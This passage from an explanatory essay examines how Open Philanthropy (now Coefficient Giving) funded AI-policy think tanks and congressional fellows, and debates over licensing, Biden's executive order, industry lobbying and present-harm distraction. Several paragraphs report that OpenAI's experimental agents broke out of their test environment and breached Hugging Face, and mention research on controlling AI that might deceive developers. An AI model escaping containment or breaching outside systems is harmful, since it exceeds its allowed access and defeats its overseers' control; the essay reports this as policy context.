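The think tanks received far more money than the fellows, though the fellows drew the most attention. CSET got $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, together almost all of its funding. RAND received $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity, and Matheny could spend both grants at his discretion. He had been CSET's founding director and later served on Horizon's advisory board.

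Bordelon's most awkward discovery for RAND was an email that Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, sent on 19 April 2023 to people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by the founder of eBay. It contained a detailed licensing proposal, which Alstott said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said that Alstott wanted it kept private because it was unfinished, and that Open Philanthropy's money had no bearing on RAND's recommendations. The timing looks bad because the first grant came in the same month, but the proposal may well have been older than the grant, since it had already reached about 40 staffers.

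Hiday said strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing RAND's findings. CSET's spokesperson said the center has complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and pointed out that some of its researchers emphasise harms from existing AI. The Center for a New American Security, which had received several grants for work on advanced AI, said it takes no institutional positions.

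Even if all of these statements are true, the money could still matter. A funder who wants more research on catastrophic risk can pay people who already think the subject is important, without editing anyone's report. The Washington Examiner made much the same point in 2026, saying that donors often support people who agree with them and that this gives rich people's preferences more weight in policy. Rules against interference cannot correct for that, because funders choose whom to support before the research starts.

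### Later reporting on Horizon and the Biden White House

By late 2025 reporters were asking about export controls, which limit sales of advanced computer chips to China. The Washington Examiner found two profiles on Horizon's website. One described a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee whose work included "supporting export controls", and the other described a fellow who had researched such controls at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Both fellows received offers to stay in government. The first profile is firmer evidence than Politico had, because in it Horizon itself connected a fellow's work in Congress to one side of a policy question.

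It is less clear that the position served the funder. Many effective altruists favour export controls, but so do national security hawks who have no interest in the movement. The Examiner also reported that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to put American buyers of top chips ahead of foreign ones. His office did not respond when asked whether the fellow had helped. Horizon replied that host organisations decide what fellows do. At that point it had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. That split makes it hard to call the programme partisan, but it is weak evidence of the fellows' views on AI.

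The Examiner's April 2026 article was about the Biden White House and CSET, and Horizon was not involved. Matheny held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. Documents obtained under the Freedom of Information Act show that he used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Ben Buchanan, who ran a programme on AI and cybersecurity at CSET. Buchanan later helped design the restrictions on chip exports. Georgetown kept paying his salary and the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers paid for his White House job, whereas Horizon pays its fellows with donors' money.

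Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had complained about such appointments in letters to federal agencies in 2024. He named Moskovitz and argued that large AI companies were influencing the administration from the inside. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and that the Trump administration had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner noted that Anthropic later supported the chip restrictions, but this is poor evidence that the company influenced them. Its letter of support dates from 2025, and it was only just raising its first funding round when Buchanan entered the White House.

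Horizon has meanwhile grown. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment by Founders Pledge, reported more than 50 fellows and found that everyone who had finished had stayed in policy work. According to Horizon's more recent notice at Binghamton University, over 90 per cent moved into full-time policy and government jobs. Once an office hires a former fellow, the special limits on outside-funded fellows no longer apply. Any lasting influence the programme has probably comes more from these careers than from anything fellows draft in their first year.

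Zwetsloot said in 2023 that he hoped government would eventually hire enough experts to make such fellowships unnecessary. It was still far from doing so three years later, when Irwin (2026) reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign Congress is…* that apparently no member of the House directly employed anyone to work only on AI. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to become the first by recruiting his own fellow.

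### Coefficient Giving's spending in 2026

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, expects to give away $2 billion in 2026, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in an interview reported in TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. About half of that is for global health charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, so about $1 billion is left for AI and all other causes. In November 2025, Open Philanthropy gave $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that might deceive their developers. That grant was more than double what RAND received in the spring of 2023.

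The Redwood grant also raises the question of independence. In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called in Redwood and the evaluator METR, and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days on OpenAI's premises with two METR researchers. Berger defended philanthropy's role by saying that government moves more slowly and that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". But Redwood's funder depends mainly on money from Moskovitz and Tuna, and the year before the breach Moskovitz had moved shares in OpenAI's chief rival to his charity. Although OpenAI chose the investigators and there is no sign that the shares affected their work, Stretton's objection to the congressional fellows would apply to them too.

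Berger insisted that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Much larger donors may soon join Coefficient Giving, which has directed about $7 billion since 2014. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged shares worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to Pollard. Unlike Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, the new donors' wealth comes from an AI company that governments are trying to regulate. Many Anthropic employees, however, cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

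## Whether the money helped AI companies or displaced present harms

### Who would gain from licensing

In 2023 the fear that donors' money would help AI companies centred on licensing. Deborah Raji told Politico that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime, so it would entrench the leading ones, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Her argument depends on fixed costs. A company that wants a licence has to pay for tests, security and lawyers before it sells anything, and a small company may pay nearly as much as a large one. If the bill were $20 million, it would equal 1 per cent of a year's sales for a company that sells $2 billion annually, but two years' sales for a start-up that sells $10 million annually.

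Some people who fear extinction might accept that result. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, said in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Politico article from the end of 2023, that many in the movement think having a few carefully watched companies is safer than having many companies. Jeff Alstott of RAND had a similar aim when he privately proposed licensing to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI. A licence that anyone could easily get would not constrain it much. Because the proposal was not public, the start-ups that stood to lose could hardly argue against it.

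Alstott's boss, Jason Matheny, also supported licensing and recommended it to the House Science Committee. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, whose work Open Philanthropy had funded, recommended it in his writing and speaking. Sam Altman of OpenAI had also urged Congress to adopt it.

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that Raji had the effect backwards. He said rules for the most advanced models would "create unique hurdles and costs" for rich companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, while start-ups and independent researchers would be exempt because they build less dangerous systems. He is right about start-ups that never try to build an advanced model, but one trying to compete with OpenAI would lose its exemption as it got close and then face the full cost. The effect therefore depends largely on where Congress sets the threshold and whether it changes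 that threshold as computing gets cheaper.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, tweeted in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". This counts against the idea that Open Philanthropy promoted licensing as a favour to its friends, since Anthropic was the company it had the closest ties to. Clark's tweet didn't commit Anthropic to anything, and a company can profit from a rule it opposes. Still, the two companies that were supposed to benefit from licensing disagreed in public about whether they wanted it.

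Congress did not enact Senators Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing plan, and by 2026 legislators were working on other bills. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach that July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced an amended FRONTIER Act, according to Wang's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026).

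Anthropic also drafted a bill, which leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, described it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He was not sure it would be better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. This is better evidence for Raji's worry than Alstott's proposal was, because Alstott worked for a think tank that took a donor's money, whereas Anthropic drafted rules for its own industry that would also have overridden state rules.

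### RAND and Biden's executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. According to *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, RAND "played a crucial role" in drafting it, a few months after receiving Open Philanthropy's grants. Senator Ted Cruz, citing Politico, wrote to Matheny that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4, on the safety of advanced models (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). RAND's spokesperson had said that RAND provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

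Cruz also pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee. But Alstott testified less than six weeks before Biden signed the order, and he may have been recommending what he knew the White House was already planning, so the match does not show who influenced whom. The drafts are much stronger evidence. Cruz was wrong to call Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, since its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. Unlike Raji, he objected mainly because he thought the order would let the government control what Americans say and read.

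Section 4 of the order required developers of powerful models to tell the government when they were training one and to share the results of their red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *What Does Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Actually Say* that this was perhaps the most tangible action in the order. Companies still did not need permission to build a model.

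The order also covered much of what Raji and other critics wanted. A year later, in *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), the White House described work on privacy, civil rights, consumers and workers alongside safety and security, and said agencies had finished more than a hundred tasks on schedule. The White House was reporting on its own work, so its account deserves some caution, but concern about catastrophe plainly did not push civil rights out of the order. Civil rights and safety did not get equal force, though. Axios noted that the order largely did not try to regulate the private sector, and the main exception was the reporting duty, in the section RAND had worked on.

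Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending both the civil rights provisions and the reporting duty, which had lasted less than fifteen months. Agencies had already carried out many of their tasks by then, so not all of the work was lost. But if Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND helped to produce Section 4, the result was a policy that a new president could revoke.

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, has claimed more lasting results for this kind of work. He wrote that most concrete progress on the worst risks came from "dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". His possible examples, which did not include licensing, were the network of government AI safety institutes, the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose models, companies' own safety policies, and export controls on chips and chip-making equipment.

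Muehlhauser had an obvious reason to think well of the work he funded, and he did not say how much of it depended on his grants. His account is still useful to critics because it confirms that people who shared the funder's concerns were shaping policy out of public view. Some of the results did not last. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's rule restricting chip exports, the Washington Examiner reported. Muehlhauser also thought a lack of political will was the biggest obstacle to reducing the risks, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that his side had captured Washington.

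### Industry money and the attack from the right

Hanson said in 2023 that the money for AI policy fellows and staff was "overwhelmingly lopsided" in effective altruists' favour. Spending on AI policy as a whole no longer favours them. The AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, over 300 times the $310,000 that the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm spent. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has $125 million for elections. Meta is spending another $65 million to elect state officials who favour AI.

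By comparison, Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET and RAND and for the first Horizon fellows came to about $115 million over five years, roughly what the industry now spends on lobbying in a single year. But the two kinds of money buy different things. A fellow already works in a senator's office, where a lobbyist has to ask for a meeting. Research grants can also keep experts employed for years, so that they are available when a government wants advice, as Biden's did in 2023. Even so, companies now clearly have the means to make themselves heard over Moskovitz's grantees.

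The companies are also divided. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. According to Wang, it was also the largest contributor to Obernolte's 2026 campaign and the second largest to Lieu's. These payments connect a company to the legislators who write AI bills far more directly than a fellowship does.

Trump officials and AI investors now make a charge that sounds a lot like Gebru's, that rich believers are paying to spread fear of AI. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) reports that in mid-September 2026 the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", seemingly unprompted. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (2026), Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, which sells AI software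 to the military, called effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and accused its followers of trying to restrict Americans' access to AI.

Gebru wants the government to enforce the law against AI companies and place new duties on them, while these critics mostly want it to leave the companies alone. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, described the attacks as a way to discredit public worry about AI before it turns into legislation. If that was the aim, it was not working, since 63 per cent of Americans in a recent Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

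Some of the people making the charge also have money at stake. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, told CBS News fear of AI was "becoming a panic". The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) described his extensive AI investments and accused him of steering policy to benefit the industry. The watchdog is openly hostile to Sacks, but anyone who thinks Moskovitz's Anthropic shares made his grants suspect should be at least as worried about an adviser with AI investments.

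Wang's article appeared in the Stanford Review, a conservative student paper that Peter Thiel co-founded. Wang alleged that effective altruists made a "premeditated effort" to use the Hugging Face breach and an open letter from AI company employees to win support for a slowdown. Much of the evidence consists of personal connections. For example, one leader of a group that helped with the letter had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum and had spoken at one of the movement's conferences in 2016. Gebru's 2022 op-ed relied on the same kind of evidence about Thiel and Musk, and it is no stronger in Wang's article. About 1,300 employees of the leading laboratories signed the letter, and they had their own reasons to be alarmed after the breach.

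### Attention to present harms

Suresh Venkatasubramanian gave the best reason to think that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. He told Politico that Congress has a very short attention span for technology: "we get one shot and then Congress is going to stop paying attention". If he is right, every hearing on extinction takes time that could have gone to a rule on discrimination. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, complained at a House hearing in October 2023 that legislators kept fixating on "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction".

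In November 2023, a researcher from the Future of Life Institute urged Lieu at a film screening to restrict open-source models, which anyone can download. Lieu said afterwards that the people who warned him about existential threats seemed sincere, but very few of them ever asked him to regulate biased facial recognition. His remark shows what advocates were asking for, but not that he or anyone else in Congress dropped a bill on facial recognition as a result.

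The one first-hand account of money changing what a grantee studied concerns biology, not AI. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, told Politico that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had repeatedly pressed researchers to focus on global catastrophic biological risks to win future grants from Open Philanthropy. The center replied that its work on large-scale biological threats long predated its first grant from the funder in 2016, and that the funder had not paid it to study existential risks. Neither side produced documents, and the second part of the reply doesn't fully answer Connell, whose claim was about catastrophic rather than existential risks.

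Defenders of the funding, including RAND's spokesperson, say that governments can address both kinds of danger at once. Open Philanthropy's Alexander Berger told Politico it was a mistake to treat his group's focus on catastrophe as "a dismissal of all other research", and added that critics had called its work on pandemics speculative until COVID arrived. Samuel Hammond, an economist sympathetic to effective altruism, also said Washington should address both. But in the same interview he called questions about racial bias in facial recognition a "major distraction" from regulating AI, so at least one ally of the movement saw the two causes as competing and favored his own.

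Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its current effects on society, or stressed its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various risks. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about the immediate harms to begin with.

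This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary people have a fixed amount of worry, so that fearing extinction more means worrying less about everything else. It is much weaker evidence about Congress, because participants could say they were very worried about everything without giving anything up. A committee chair who schedules a hearing on biological weapons cannot use the same afternoon for a hearing on hiring software, and a senator with one AI specialist has to decide what that person works on. Reading a few headlines is also quite different from meeting the same advocates month after month. A better test would count hearings, bills and staff hours before and after the money arrived, and compare AI with other areas of technology policy.

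Congress acted on at least one present harm after two years of warnings about extinction. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The warnings may still have distracted Congress, which might otherwise have passed more laws against present harms.

The imbalance in funding is easier to document. Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). The Omidyar Network, the group that had received Alstott's email, committed $30 million to work on present harms. Raji told Politico that the civil rights and consumer groups on her side were outgunned, and these sums support her claim. They don't show that one cause took money from the other, because nobody knows whether Moskovitz and Tuna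 would have spent the $336 million on civil rights if they had not feared catastrophe. They might well have spent it on other causes they already funded, such as mosquito nets.

Whether the attention was wasted depends partly on whether the dangers were real, and there is now evidence for some that critics called science fiction in 2023. More than 1,200 of OpenAI's experimental agents worked together in the Hugging Face breach. Lieu, who had been unsure in 2023 whether AI posed such threats, said the danger was "no longer theoretical". A serious break-in is still very far from human extinction, for which there can be no direct evidence in advance. But Foushee had listed cybersecurity among the concrete concerns that deserved attention instead of science fiction. A rule that makes companies contain AI systems that can exploit software flaws would therefore address a present harm as well as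 a future one.

### Criticism from AI safety advocates

By late 2026, some people who take the danger of advanced AI very seriously were also criticizing effective altruism's ties to the industry. On 19 November, the day Anthropic went public, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI.

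People as well as money connect Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) described moving to the company after almost seven years at the grantmaker. He had led the team that examined the beliefs behind Open Philanthropy's priorities, including its beliefs about AI, and his new job was to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. Someone who fears advanced AI may sincerely think a laboratory is the best place to make it safer. But Open Philanthropy staff who might want to work at Anthropic one day have a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if they own no shares.

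The day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety and others released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster. Both could sign because the statement only criticizes Anthropic and does not propose a law.

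Although the Center for AI Safety had taken Open Philanthropy's money, it led a public attack on a company in which Moskovitz's charity held shares.
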